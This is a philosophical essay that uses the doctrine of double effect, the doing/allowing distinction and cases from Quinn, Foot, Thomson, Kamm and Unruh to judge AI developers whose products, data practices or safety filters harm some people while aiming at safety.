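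A developer that releases a flawed system to learn from its failures comes closer to using people as a means. Quinn imagined doctors facing a new, deadly disease without enough money to treat everyone. In one version, they treat the patients who are easiest to cure and leave the stubborn cases untreated. In the other, they leave the stubborn cases untreated to watch how the disease develops. Only the doctors in the second version use the untreated patients as guinea pigs.

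Suppose two companies each sell a health chatbot that sometimes tells people having heart attacks to lie down and rest. The first company released its chatbot because it helps most patients, and it records the mistakes so that it can correct them. It would prefer that there were none. The second company already has a correction but holds it back for a month so that its safety researchers can collect more examples of the failure. It is using people as a means to safety, because its plan depends on their getting bad advice.

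Muir doubts that Quinn's medical pair isolates the effect of intention. The doctors who only observe the disease also leave the easy cases untreated, so they fail people they could have saved. The chatbot companies differ in the same way. The second company could have protected its users and didn't, which would have been wrong even if it had withheld the correction out of laziness. The comparison supports the complaint against the second company, but it doesn't prove that the company's purpose makes its conduct wrong.

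Real releases often lie between these two. OpenAI and other laboratories defend releasing systems in stages partly on the grounds that they learn things from real use that they could not learn in testing. Learning from users in this way is no worse than a hospital studying the results of its treatments, as long as the developer would have released the system anyway for the good it does. But a developer that skips paid testing because the public will find the flaws for free is relying on people to run into them, even though it may hope the flaws turn out to be harmless.

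### How narrowly may a laboratory describe its means?

Personal data is useful to a laboratory because people wrote it, so copying it looks like a means to safety. But the laboratory can reply that it wanted only the words and that any loss of privacy was a side effect. Whether that reply works depends on when a harm is so close to what someone intends that they must count as intending the harm too, which philosophers call the *closeness problem*.

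*Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) retells Philippa Foot's example of explorers in a flooding cave. A fat man is stuck in the only exit, and the others blow him up with dynamite. It would be ridiculous for them to say that they meant only to get him out of the way and that his death was a side effect. *Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a gunman who accepts a contract to sneak into a zoo and kill the first mammal he sees. It turns out to be the zookeeper, and the gunman pleads that he intended only to kill a mammal.

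Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, defends the doctrine of double effect but acknowledges how hard it has been to say when a harm is too close to what someone intends to count as a side effect. Without such a limit, almost any harm could count as unintended. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest version of the problem is still unsolved.

There are several ways to describe the laboratory's use of the teacher's post about her epilepsy. The laboratory might say it wants text from which a model can learn patterns of language. A novelist's invented post would have served equally well, so the laboratory doesn't need any fact about her, and her loss of privacy is a side effect. Or it might say it wants what real people write to each other. Then it needs people like her, though it doesn't need what she disclosed to be true. A critic would say the laboratory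 is taking people's disclosures without asking them, which makes their loss of control part of the means.

Quinn's version seems to avoid the choice among these descriptions, because the laboratory involves the teacher on purpose under any of them. But his definition is too broad, since a court that summons someone for jury duty also involves that person on purpose and restricts their liberty. Quinn therefore limited the special objection to acts that would infringe a right anyway. Whether it applies to copying data then depends on which account of privacy is correct. If the teacher has a right to control who copies her post, the laboratory infringes that right as a means, and the objection applies. But if Marmor is right that copying alone infringes no right, it does not apply.

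McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, finds Quinn's limit too lenient. He imagines a man who asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows, hoping to inherit a fortune on the one-in-a-million chance that lightning kills the uncle. The request infringes no right, since people may ask each other such favours, yet there is obviously something wrong with it. McMahan proposes to treat an intended effect on someone as equivalent to an intended harm if the agent believes either that the effect is itself bad for the person under another description, or that it will be enough, in the circumstances, to cause them significant harm or a high probability of it.

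| Version of the doctrine | If copying the post takes away control that she has a right to | If only exposure infringes her right |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, with the means described narrowly | Side effect | Side effect |
| Quinn | Direct agency | Direct agency only if the model exposes her |
| McMahan | Direct agency | Indirect agency, unless exposure is likely |

The exposure in the last column is a problem for Quinn's definition of direct agency. Fischer and colleagues describe Jack, who wants Sam out of the library so that he can ask Mary for a date. Jack lies to Sam about music at a coffeehouse, knowing that drunk drivers are racing on the way there, and one of them kills Sam. By Quinn's definition this is direct agency, because Jack used Sam's absence and Sam died as a result. But Sam's death was of no use to Jack, just as the civilians' deaths were of no use to the tactical bomber.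 Similarly, a leak of the teacher's post would result from the laboratory's use of her words but wouldn't help the laboratory.

McMahan's version works better for the leak when each person's risk is tiny. Even if the laboratory expected ten such leaks among the millions of people whose posts it copied, it would be acting indirectly towards each of the ten people exposed.

The gunman's plea is a good reason not to let the laboratory choose the narrowest description of its own conduct. Still, the invented post shows that using someone's words differs from wanting to expose that person. The teacher's stronger complaint under the doctrine is that the laboratory used her without asking. Clearview can't draw the same distinction, because it sells the stranger's loss of anonymity. Its customers pay to find out who a stranger is, so an invented face would be no use to them.

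McMahan also allows that some facts cancel the objection to using people, such as their consent or a duty to do what the agent intends for them. Such a duty is why a court may summon jurors. An AI company would have to ask people for their data even if, as it might claim, everyone has a duty to contribute data to help prevent extinction. Unlike a court, it has no public authority to call on people and no rules about whom to excuse.

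### Does it matter what the developer intends?

Thomson thought the whole approach was mistaken. She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She argued that it would be absurd to tell him that it depends on what he would intend in dropping the bombs. Similarly, Kamm (2013) argues in *Who Turned the Trolley?* that if the driver of a runaway trolley may steer it away from five people and towards one, he may still do so when his only reason is that the one person is his enemy.

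Scanlon, in *Intention and Permissibility*, suggests that people confuse using a moral principle to decide what to do with using it to judge how someone decided. The driver's hatred shows that he is a bad man, but it doesn't make turning the trolley wrong. Markoč defends the same conclusion, arguing that intentions may show whether someone deserves blame but are never themselves a reason why an act is permissible or forbidden. On this view, a regulator deciding whether the face recognition firm may keep selling should consider the arrests, the benefits and the alternatives, but not whether an executive wanted to prevent extinction or get a bonus.

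Defenders of the doctrine have replied to both Thomson and Scanlon. Thomson also relied on a case in which others may rightly encourage a doctor to give a dying patient a lethal injection, whatever the doctor's intention. Walen answers that even if they may, it doesn't follow that the doctor may give the injection whatever the intention. Wołk objects that Scanlon attacks an absolutist version of the doctrine, in which permissibility depends on intention alone. Mangan's four conditions already require more than the right intention.

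*Scanlon on Permissibility and Double Effect* argues that permissibility should depend on what the agent actually believes, whereas Scanlon thinks it depends on what the agent should have known. Scanlon's standard seems better for companies, because if only actual beliefs counted, a firm that never checked its error rates could have a better excuse than one that did.

Muir offers the most useful reply for judging a company. She separates the doctrine into a test of character, which looks at intentions, and a test of permissibility, which asks whether the harm actually helps bring about the good. The second test doesn't require knowing what an executive intends, and it avoids some of the difficulty of saying what an organisation intends. By this test, the health chatbot's bad advice is a means because it produces the researchers' examples, while a wrongful arrest is a side effect because it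 produces no revenue. David Enoch, however, doubts that the doctrine's distinction matters for institutions as it does for individuals.

Intentions can still help predict what someone will do next, as Scanlon himself accepts. A company that wants more failures to study has a reason to leave a flaw unfixed. But critics should be careful about inferring an intention from a bad result. Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and says that he doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said that he harmed it intentionally, but when the programme helped, only 23% said that he helped intentionally. People who already condemn the face recognition firm may be too quick to conclude that it intended the arrests.

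### Side effects that a developer could prevent

Some side effects seem just as bad as harms used as a means. In an example of Foot's that Kamm recalls, a doctor may not use a gas that would save five patients but kill a bystander who can't be moved. The bystander's death does nothing to help the five, but most people would still forbid the treatment. The firm's sales are similar because they fund a possible rescue and put other people in jail as a side effect.

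Fischer and colleagues go further. In one of their cases, someone saves valuable library books by carrying a bomb away from them to the table where Mary is working, and it kills her. They think this treatment of her is so objectionable partly because her death serves no purpose. The arrested man could make the same complaint about his 30 hours in jail, which were of no use to the firm.

The doctrine of double effect excuses a harmful side effect only if the benefit is large enough, and plausible versions also require people to look for a less harmful way to achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor couldn't justify treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that he only foresaw the death. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) defines the doctrine to cover only cases where some harm is necessary and the agent chooses the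 least harmful option. Human rights courts often ask, similarly, whether a less intrusive measure was available.

Michael Walzer added that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. The doctrine therefore doesn't excuse the eight arrests that trained examiners would prevent, even if the firm's executives sincerely regret them. The executives might object that the money for examiners would do more good in safety research. But Walzer's requirement applies to whoever causes the harm, so the firm should first pay from its profits and its executives' bonuses. If the only money left were for safety research, the doctrine alone wouldn't settle how much research the firm should give up to prevent eight arrests.

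The two arrests that the examiners would miss are better candidates for a double-effect justification, because they serve no purpose and the firm would have taken reasonable steps to avoid them. The firm would still need a good enough reason to permit them. On one Catholic account, whether the reason is good enough depends partly on how certain the bad effect is, which counts against the firm.

### Facts that would change the classification

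If the doctrine is sound, it counts most against companies that experiment on the public or sell the exposure. It somewhat strengthens the case against training on people's data without asking, but not the case against selling software that leads to wrongful arrests. These judgements all depend on how a company makes its money and what it learns from the harm.

The wrongful arrests would look much more like a means if police chiefs bought the software to raise their arrest figures and didn't care whether the charges held up. The firm's revenue would then come partly from jailing the wrong people. The firm would also be using those people if it sought out careless police forces because their mistakes helped improve the software. Merely studying a wrongful arrest afterwards wouldn't make it a means, just as investigating a plane crash doesn't make the crash an experiment.

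The harm done by hiring software would become a means rather than a side effect if employers paid extra for a version that rejected older applicants, perhaps to save on health insurance. The same would be true of a laboratory's use of data if it chose private messages because they were private, for example to teach a model how people talk when they think nobody else is listening.

Sales contracts, data-selection rules and release plans could show whether a developer is using present harms as a means to safety. The most telling evidence might be how long the developer took to correct a flaw after learning how. A long delay could mean that the company was short of engineers. But if its researchers spent that time collecting new examples of the failure, the company was using the people harmed as experimental subjects.

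## Doing and allowing harm when the developer also creates the danger

Few people would let a company that knowingly leaves its own flaw in a product say that it is only failing to protect the people whom the flaw will hurt. Catastrophic risk raises the same problem on a larger scale. In the simplest version of the example, the face recognition firm has nothing to do with the danger from advanced AI, so its research helps people as a passer-by helps a child who has fallen into a pond. A laboratory that builds the most powerful models may be rescuing a child whom it pushed in. If its safety work counts as refraining from harm rather than giving aid, the laboratory has a much stronger duty to do it, and could argue that this duty justifies harming a few people now.

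### What counts as doing harm

The philosopher Fiona Woollard begins her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* with a mountain rescue. A rescuer is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the other two will die. It seems she may drive on. But suppose the boulder is blocking the road, and she can get through only by pushing it down onto Charlie. She may not do that, even though in either case one man would die and two would live.

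Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by the person's role in the chain of events that leads to the harm. Someone does harm by starting the chain or by keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by removing an obstacle in its way or by not stepping in. Quinn looked instead at a person's most direct contribution to the harm, which is an action when they do harm and a failure to act when they allow it. The rescuer's driving explains Charlie's death only because it explains why she didn't free him. On Woollard's account, which develops Foot's, someone does harm if an unbroken chain of *substantial* facts (roughly, facts about what happens rather than what fails to happen) connects their behaviour to the victim.

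Quinn counted some failures to act as doing harm rather than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes his case of a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone on the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thought the passenger kills this person, because the train is acting on his behalf. A company that sees its AI agent damaging someone's systems and leaves it running because the agent is earning money would be in much the same position.

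Withdrawing protection is harder to classify because it can be either doing or allowing harm. If a firefighter sets up a net for a man falling from a burning building and the man's enemy takes it away, the enemy kills the man. But someone who cancels a donation that his accountant was about to make by mistake only allows the recipients to die. According to McMahan, withdrawing protection counts as allowing harm only if the person who withdraws it also provided it, and it either isn't working yet or needs further contributions from that person. The face recognition firm's research needs new money every year, so if the firm stopped selling its software and the research ended, the firm would be allowing a risk to rise rather than raising it.

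Foot thought that interfering with people requires more justification than withholding help. Quinn argued that if others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. Woollard adds that people also need some protection from demands for help, or their time and property would not be their own either.

James Rachels tried to show that the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no moral weight. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and watches him die. Jones seems just as bad. Quinn answers that the distinction is about how much it takes to justify a harm, and neither man has any justification. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the distinction isn't important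 in the right way to potential victims. Someone about to die in a catastrophe may not care whether a laboratory caused it or failed to prevent it, but Quinn's defence is about the interest people have in not being available for others to use.

### If someone else would have built it

Laboratories often say that others will build powerful AI anyway. That may affect how much difference a laboratory makes, but it doesn't turn doing harm into allowing it. In an example from Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits to do it if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died anyway, but Sassan clearly killed him. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) similarly say that an arms dealer should not sell weapons to a brutal dictator even if a less scrupulous competitor would make the sale.

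The laboratories have a better argument than Sassan, because they say their models will be safer than their rivals'. To make his case more like theirs, suppose that Sassan misses one time in six, that Baxter never misses, and that Baxter will go home once Sassan has fired. Victor is then more likely to survive if Sassan shoots. But Sassan can hardly claim to be protecting Victor if he could have stopped Baxter instead. A laboratory doesn't want anyone dead, which makes its conduct far less wicked, and it has a stronger defence if it has seriously tried to get binding limits on every company and failed. But it can still be doing harm even if the risk of extinction would be higher without it. The expected-value argument leaves this out because it only compares the world with the laboratory to the world without it.

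### The surgeon and the poisoner

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gives a reason to doubt that a laboratory may harm a few people now, even if it would otherwise kill billions later through a danger it helped to create. A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs, and a healthy young man who could supply them all has refused. Almost everyone agrees that the surgeon may not cut him up. Thomson then supposes that the five are ill because the surgeon, tired and careless, gave them the wrong drug, or, in a worse version, because he poisoned them to inherit their money and has since repented. If they die, he will have killed five people, but he still may not kill the young man to save them.

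Thomson asks why the present should matter so much, since the surgeon will have killed either five people or one. She answers that people can choose only among the options open to them when they decide. The surgeon has already poisoned his patients, but he can still choose whether to kill the young man. Killing him would save five lives and improve the surgeon's moral record. If saving five lives doesn't justify the killing, Thomson argues, improving the surgeon's record can't justify it either.

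Jason Hanna's example of a poisoner separates two parts of this problem. A woman has put poison in a teapot, and a man will drink from it unless she warns him. Unruh discusses two variations in *Letting Climate Change*. In one, the poisoner has time either to warn the man or to save two strangers from drowning, and it seems she ought to warn him, though this saves fewer people. In the other, two people are going to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by running over a stranger trapped on the road, which seems impermissible.

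The poisoner's potential victims have a special claim on her but not on the stranger. If a laboratory has endangered everyone, the man in jail and the teacher whose post it copied are in the stranger's position. It would also be odd if causing the danger gave someone more freedom to harm others. Suppose a passer-by learns about the tea and sets off along the same road. If he may not run over the stranger, surely the poisoner may not either.

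These examples involve killing one person to save a handful, and the verdict may change when many more lives are at stake or the right is minor. A threshold deontologist could let the poisoner drive on if the tea were going to kill a million people, but would let the passer-by do so too. Thomson grants, a little reluctantly, that someone may infringe trivial property rights to save five people from a trolley, and the poisoner may certainly trample a flower bed to reach the teapot. If copying an old forum post is no worse than that, a laboratory could do it to make a dangerous model safe. But an innocent rescuer could do it too, so the permission doesn't come from having created the danger.

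### Letting oneself do harm

A poisoner who keeps quiet is *letting herself do harm*, because she fails to stop her own earlier act from killing someone. Ingmar Persson finds it hard to explain why this should be worse than letting someone else's poison kill, but not as bad as poisoning someone now. He thinks it mysterious that the present should matter so much. He also sees an air of "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in people who care more about their own violations of rights than about everyone else's.

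Unruh replies that the poisoner should be concerned for the people she has wronged, not for her own innocence. People who put others at risk owe it to them to prevent the harm or make up for it. This duty is stronger than the duty to help strangers, but weaker than the duty not to harm anyone now. Unruh therefore classifies letting oneself do harm as a way of allowing harm, though one that is unusually hard to justify.

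The duty seems to hold even under some uncertainty. In one of Unruh's examples, the woman isn't sure whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea, and has to choose between pouring it away and saving five strangers who have certainly swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks the woman may pour the tea away even if she is only 75% sure that she put arsenic in it. That is much higher than the probability people usually give for an AI catastrophe, and the intuition might not hold if the chance were one in a million.

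Unruh extends the duty to foreseeable harms. Hanna describes a woman who will become violent in her sleep unless she buys an expensive drug. She should buy it even though donating the money would do more good. Similarly, a laboratory that expects its next model to be dangerous should pay for safeguards before donating to other causes, and it shouldn't present those safeguards as a gift to humanity.

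Unruh applies this idea mainly to climate change. Suppose a government pays for coal-fired power stations, and fifty years later it has a chance to limit the damage. If it does nothing, it lets itself do harm, even though all its ministers have changed. A country that caused much of the warming must also do more to meet its obligations than keep its present emissions low. Unruh contrasts a city council that bought faulty railway switches with a pressure group that could have made the council replace them. If an accident follows, the council has let itself do harm, while the group has only allowed harm.

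The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that released the weights of a dangerous model years ago. It is still responsible for creating that danger even if its next model is safe, whereas an outside evaluator that overlooked the danger only allowed it. The comparison with climate change is limited, because carbon dioxide from past decades is already in the air, while much of the danger from AI would come from models nobody has built yet. A laboratory can prevent its share of that danger by not building them.

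A company may also have already started on a wrongful remedy. In another of Hanna's cases, a woman who has endangered five people presses a button that will save them but kill someone else. She can still press a second button that cancels both effects. Hanna thinks the woman must press it, because she should never have pressed the first. Unruh is less sure, since pressing it would put the five back in danger. A laboratory would face a similar choice if it had launched a harmful product to pay for making its models safe and was now considering withdrawing it. Unlike the woman, it could withdraw the product and also stop building the models.

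### Harming people now to prevent one's own later wrongs

Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, considers whether someone may kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. When other people would kill the five, a common argument against killing the one is that each person has a special reason not to kill anyone herself. Johnson points out that this argument doesn't settle the case where all the killings would be hers. If she simply aimed to kill as few people as possible, she should kill the one. Johnson rejects this conclusion and argues that constraints are relative to a time as well as to a person.

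Côté (2021) defends the opposite view in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One’s Own Rights Violations*. He argues that people have a duty to violate a few rights if this is necessary to prevent themselves from later violating more rights that are at least as stringent. He thinks this follows from widely accepted rules about consistent choice. Suppose a woman knows on Sunday that she will kill five people on Friday unless she kills one on Monday. On Sunday all the killings are in the future, and killing one looks better than killing five. If she refuses on Monday because that killing is now in the present, she has changed her mind without learning anything new.

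Suppose a laboratory expects to train a dangerous model in two years, and could make it much safer by secretly copying private medical records today. On Johnson's view, the laboratory may not infringe the patients' rights in order to prevent a wrong it would itself commit later. On Côté's view, it must copy the records if doing so is necessary and the rights it would otherwise violate are at least as stringent as the patients'. But the copying isn't necessary, because the laboratory could decide not to train the model.

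The laboratory might reply that it could stop but knows it won't, because its investors and rivals will pressure it to continue. *Preempting Oneself* (Katz 1999) discusses a similar problem, in which an editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, but if he accepts, he will never write the review. *Possibilists* think he should accept, because he could accept and then write it, while *actualists* think he should refuse, because he wouldn't actually write it.

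A possibilist would tell the laboratory to leave the records alone and not train the model. An actualist might let it copy the records because it will train the model anyway. But on that view, the worse a company expects to behave, the more it is permitted to do to other people to limit the damage. A reader commenting on *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* warns that it may be easy to "create a crisis that you can then 'solve' by ...", and there is a similar legal reason to be wary of defendants who created their own emergency. The actualist defence is more convincing from a safety researcher who has no power to stop the training than from the board, which has that power and so can't treat its own decision as a given.

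People who distrust their future selves can often take precautions that burden mainly themselves. Katz tells the story of Arthur MacArthur, an American army captain in New Orleans whom a cotton broker tried to bribe. MacArthur handed the money to the Treasury and asked to leave his post, explaining, "They are getting close to my price." Katz then imagines that the army refuses, and that MacArthur deliberately commits a minor offence so that it will transfer him as punishment. He is easy to forgive because he bears most of the burden. An AI company could do something similar by giving an outside body the power to halt its training, whereas copying patients' records puts the burden on other people.

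Even a good outcome wouldn't show that the company had been entitled to go ahead. In another of Katz's examples, a man can heroically save ten lives later only if he first tortures a child. People judge a whole life by adding up its good and bad deeds, so if he does it, he may end up with a better overall record than a man who did neither. A deontologist would still say that he should not have tortured the child, because a better record overall doesn't give anyone permission in advance.

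### The paralysis argument

In the argument so far, a catastrophe years from now counts as something a laboratory does if its models contribute to it. MacAskill and Mogensen show that counting remote effects this way can lead to an absurd conclusion.

1. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a tiny change in timing means that a different child is born.
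2. Over the generations, the people who exist because of the trip will cause many deaths, including fatal road accidents, and will prevent many others.
3. The driver has no more reason to expect deaths than rescues. But if the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons to benefit people, the rescues don't make up for the deaths.
4. Someone who sits still at home mostly allows whatever happens. People should therefore do as little as possible.

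MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of magic dice. Anyone who rolls them gets a dollar, and the roll will either save a life or kill someone. Most deontologists would refuse to roll, but driving to the supermarket seems to be a similar gamble, so they conclude that the usual constraints face a serious problem. In the published version of *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen suggest that the most promising solution is to accept a very demanding duty to benefit people in the long run. This would suit a laboratory that says it is working for humanity's future, but it wouldn't excuse the ten arrests, which are neither remote nor unforeseeable.

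Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, offers a less drastic solution. If an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, given what is known beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The trip to the supermarket is as likely to save any particular person as to kill them, so the driver may make the trip.

A laboratory can't avoid the constraint this way if its own staff think that its models could kill everyone. The deaths might be years away and come about through other people's choices, but training the models foreseeably raises everyone's risk, so the constraint applies with full strength. The laboratory also can't avoid it by pointing to a rival that would do worse. Sassan's shot doesn't raise Victor's risk either, given that Baxter is waiting, so the test has to leave out what other wrongdoers would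 do.

A laboratory that really does offset the danger it creates is harder to judge. Suppose its models raise the risk of extinction by five in a million, while its research makes other companies' models safer and lowers the risk by six in a million. Everyone's risk falls by one in a million, so the laboratory's conduct seems permissible under Unruh's condition. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this kind of reasoning because of an example from Kamm. A town buys an automated ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever stopping would lead to the deaths of more than one patient on board. The ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival, but using it still seems wrong.

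The laboratory's offset is easier to defend than the ambulance, which kills a pedestrian so that other people can live. If the laboratory's models caused human extinction, nobody would have gained from anyone else's death. The face recognition firm is more like the ambulance, because ten people go to jail while everyone else benefits. The firm also fails Unruh's test if only people in a police database can be wrongly matched, because its sales then leave those people worse off on balance.

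### Firms that add to the danger and firms that don't

If the face recognition firm adds nothing to catastrophic risk, its research is aid against a danger it did not create. The firm contributes to ten arrests by selling the software, and would only allow a slightly higher risk of extinction if it stopped. Its position is like the rescuer's when the boulder blocks her road, except that jail is much less bad than death and police officers make the arrests. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore counts against the sales. Someone who accepts the distinction could still permit the sales if the safety gain were above a threshold, or if the firm were only complicit in what the police did and so needed less justification.

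A laboratory that adds to the danger has less benefit to cite as a justification for harming people. Suppose its models raise the risk of extinction by five in a million, and its safety research then removes four of the five. Its work as a whole still causes 8,000 more deaths in expectation than if nobody had built those models, even though it could describe the research as saving 32,000 lives. The research only partly fulfills the laboratory's duty to the people it endangered, so it can't count as a benefit that entitles the laboratory to harm someone else.

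Not building the models would remove all five without requiring anyone's private data or a wrongful arrest. The laboratory no longer has this option for models it has already released and can't recall. With those models, it is in the poisoner's position, and should spend its own money and give up its own plans before it takes anything from other people. If everything it could still do would harm someone, including doing nothing, the cases of the surgeon and the poisoner no longer settle the matter, because each of them could avoid harming anyone new.

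## When every option open to a developer does harm

The driver of a runaway tram, unlike the surgeon and the poisoner, will kill someone whatever he does. He can steer onto a track with five workmen on it or a track with one. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) argues that he should steer towards the one man. He has a duty not to kill the five and a duty not to kill the one, and since he can't keep both, he should do the least injury he can.

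Foot contrasts the driver of a runaway tram with a judge who could save five hostages from rioters by having an innocent man executed. If the judge refuses, he injures nobody himself and only fails to bring aid. Foot considers the duty to bring aid weaker than the duty not to injure, and she argues that even a parent may not commit murder to get food for starving children.

A developer that claims someone will get hurt whatever it does is comparing itself to the driver. A constraint against harming people can simply require the developer to stop if the developer is more like the judge, but not if it is like the driver.

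### A filter that misreads one group

In an invented example, a laboratory's chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 write in a minority dialect and the rest in standard English. Each year about ten people use its advice to poison someone. The laboratory has built a filter that would prevent eight of the ten poisonings by locking the accounts of people who ask dangerous questions. The filter would also lock out innocent users for a week at a time, and some of them would miss a deadline to apply for a job or a benefit. In a year it would wrongly lock out 1% of the users who write in standard English and 5% of those who write in the dialect. The rate is higher for the dialect because the laboratory trained the filter on too few examples of it. Engineers can correct this bias in three months.

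The laboratory has to decide what to do during those three months.

| Option | Expected poisonings | Wrongful lock-outs | Other losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the chatbot without the filter | 2.5 | None | None |
| Run it with the biased filter | 0.5 | 3,500, including 1,250 dialect writers | None |
| Pause it until the filter is ready | None | None | A million people wait three months |
| Withdraw it for good | None | None | A million people lose the chatbot |
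| Close the company | None | None | The same, and staff lose their jobs and safety research ends |

Without the filter, the laboratory enables poisonings that other people choose to commit, whereas using the filter means the laboratory itself denies service to innocent people. Refusing to serve someone usually just withholds a benefit, since nobody has a right to a chatbot. But the filter would refuse one group five times as often as everyone else, and that can wrong its members even if they could manage without the service.

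Pausing usually only forgoes a benefit, but it can also do harm. Foot points out that an actor who fails to turn up usually spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. Similarly, if a hospital relies on the chatbot to interpret for its patients, a laboratory that suddenly switches it off does harm. The laboratory could avoid most of this harm by giving notice, paying refunds and keeping the hospital's service running under supervision.

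The laboratory therefore has an option that injures almost nobody. A million people waiting three months may lose more in total than 3,500 people locked out for a week, and a consequentialist would weigh one loss against the other. But the people waiting can't complain that the laboratory has injured them, so it isn't in the position of the trolley driver, who will injure someone whichever track he takes.

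### A developer that cannot stop

Now suppose the chatbot runs on customers' own computers, and the laboratory can send updates but can't switch it off. If the laboratory sends the filter, it locks people out, but if it doesn't, poisoners go on using a product it released.

Kamm (2016), in *The Trolley Problem and Aggression*, describes a driver in much the same position, who is thrown from his runaway trolley and lands beside a switch. If he leaves the switch alone, he only lets the trolley run on, but he will have killed the five people in its path because he started it. Kamm thinks the driver may turn the trolley towards one person, which suggests that the laboratory may send the filter.

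Kamm also thinks that a passing stranger may turn the trolley. Thomson came to disagree in 2008, arguing that the stranger must let the five die but that the driver may still steer towards the one. On that view, a laboratory that released a dangerous product could impose the biased filter, but a company that had nothing to do with the danger could not. Kamm's view avoids giving the laboratory extra freedom for having caused the danger.

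Some ways of reducing harm are impermissible when every option does harm. In Kamm's view, even the driver may not push a man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Similarly, the laboratory may send the filter but may not improve it by secretly reading the private messages of people who have never used the chatbot.

A person on the track to which a trolley is diverted still has rights. Kamm thinks he may send the trolley back, even though it will then kill the five people it was first heading towards, partly because whoever turned it infringed his right not to be harmed. Someone who writes in dialect and gets round the filter to finish a job application does something much milder, and the laboratory would have little ground for complaint.

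### When a less careful company would take over

A laboratory that could pause may argue that pausing would only send its users to a worse company. This could easily be true. Suppose a rival's chatbot is identical except that it has no filter. With the filter, the laboratory's chatbot leads to two poisonings a year. If the laboratory paused and all its users moved to the rival, there would be ten. Pausing would therefore lead to more poisonings if more than a fifth of the would-be poisoners moved.

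But the rival would be supplying them, so the laboratory would be locking out innocent people to prevent harm that someone else would enable. That puts it in the judge's position. Foot thinks people may refuse to do wrong in response to a threat. Otherwise a murderer who always kept his word could make it someone's duty to kill one innocent person by threatening to kill two. She doesn't claim that the numbers never matter, though, and a threshold deontologist could let the laboratory stay if the rival were dangerous enough.

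In *Moral Coercion*, Bazargan (2014) defines the term as deliberately forcing someone to choose between two harms to other people, in order to give them a moral reason to choose the lesser one, which is the one the coercer wants. In one of his cases, a villain threatens to kill fifty hostages unless you kill her innocent enemy.

Ordinary competition doesn't fit this definition. The rival would be glad to take all the laboratory's users and doesn't want it to run a biased filter. A police chief comes closer if he threatens to buy a worse product unless a company sells him face recognition without any checks, and if he is using the company's conscience to get what he wants.

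Bazargan compares two versions of another case. In the first, a villain throws a bomb towards thirty children in a dead-end alley, expecting a passer-by to save them by throwing it in the only other direction, towards the villain's enemy. In the second, there is no villain, and an old bomb rolls off a roof. Bazargan thinks the passer-by is equally responsible for the resulting death in both versions, and that having so few options reduces her responsibility but being coerced doesn't reduce it further.

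The bystander also keeps his right not to be killed, even if the passer-by was obliged to save the children. His family may be owed compensation, from the villain if possible and otherwise from the passer-by. A laboratory under competitive pressure is more like the passer-by in the accident, because nobody forced the choice on it in order to lock out the dialect writers. The rival owes something to its own victims, but the laboratory has to compensate the people its filter harms.

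Proving that someone had coerced it wouldn't help a developer much, either. Bazargan argues that harm done to satisfy a coercer should weigh as heavily as intentional harm, because the coercer intends it. On this view, the harm is harder to justify than if the same choice had arisen by accident.

Lazar and Graham (2019) argue in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options* that an act permissible only as a lesser evil is often not required. A laboratory that is permitted to stay in the market to keep out a worse rival is therefore often permitted to leave as well, so the claim "We had no choice" would usually be false.

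### Rules for a real conflict

The laboratory that can't switch off its chatbot still has to decide whether to send the filter. One rule is to do as little harm as possible. In a year, the filter would prevent eight poisonings and wrongly lock out 14,000 people, so sending it does less harm than withholding it only if a poisoning is more than 1,750 times as bad as a lock-out. That seems likely if most victims die, but less obvious if most recover within a day.

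Another rule gives priority to the more stringent right. Someone's right not to be poisoned is much more stringent than anyone's right not to lose an account for a week, so under this rule the laboratory should send the filter however many people it locks out. The rule avoids having to decide how many lockouts would outweigh one poisoning, but it would require the laboratory to lock out everyone in the world to prevent a single poisoning. It also doesn't settle cases where the rights on both sides are equally stringent, as they are for the men on the tram tracks, unless the driver may then choose by the number of people on each side.

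Elizabeth Anscombe, replying to Foot in the same journal, questioned whether one must always save the greater number, even when doing so injures nobody. If a doctor gives the whole supply of a scarce drug to one patient who needs it all, when it could have saved five others, she thought none of the five could claim that the doctor owed it to him. The trapped laboratory's case differs because both the people its filter locks out and the people its chatbot helps someone to poison can claim that the laboratory wronged them.

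Some philosophers conclude that whatever an agent does in such a conflict is wrong. The usual objection is that if the laboratory ought to stop its chatbot from enabling poisonings and ought not to discriminate, then it ought to do both. But it can't do both, and nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Bernard Williams answered that two separate obligations don't always combine into a single obligation to do both.

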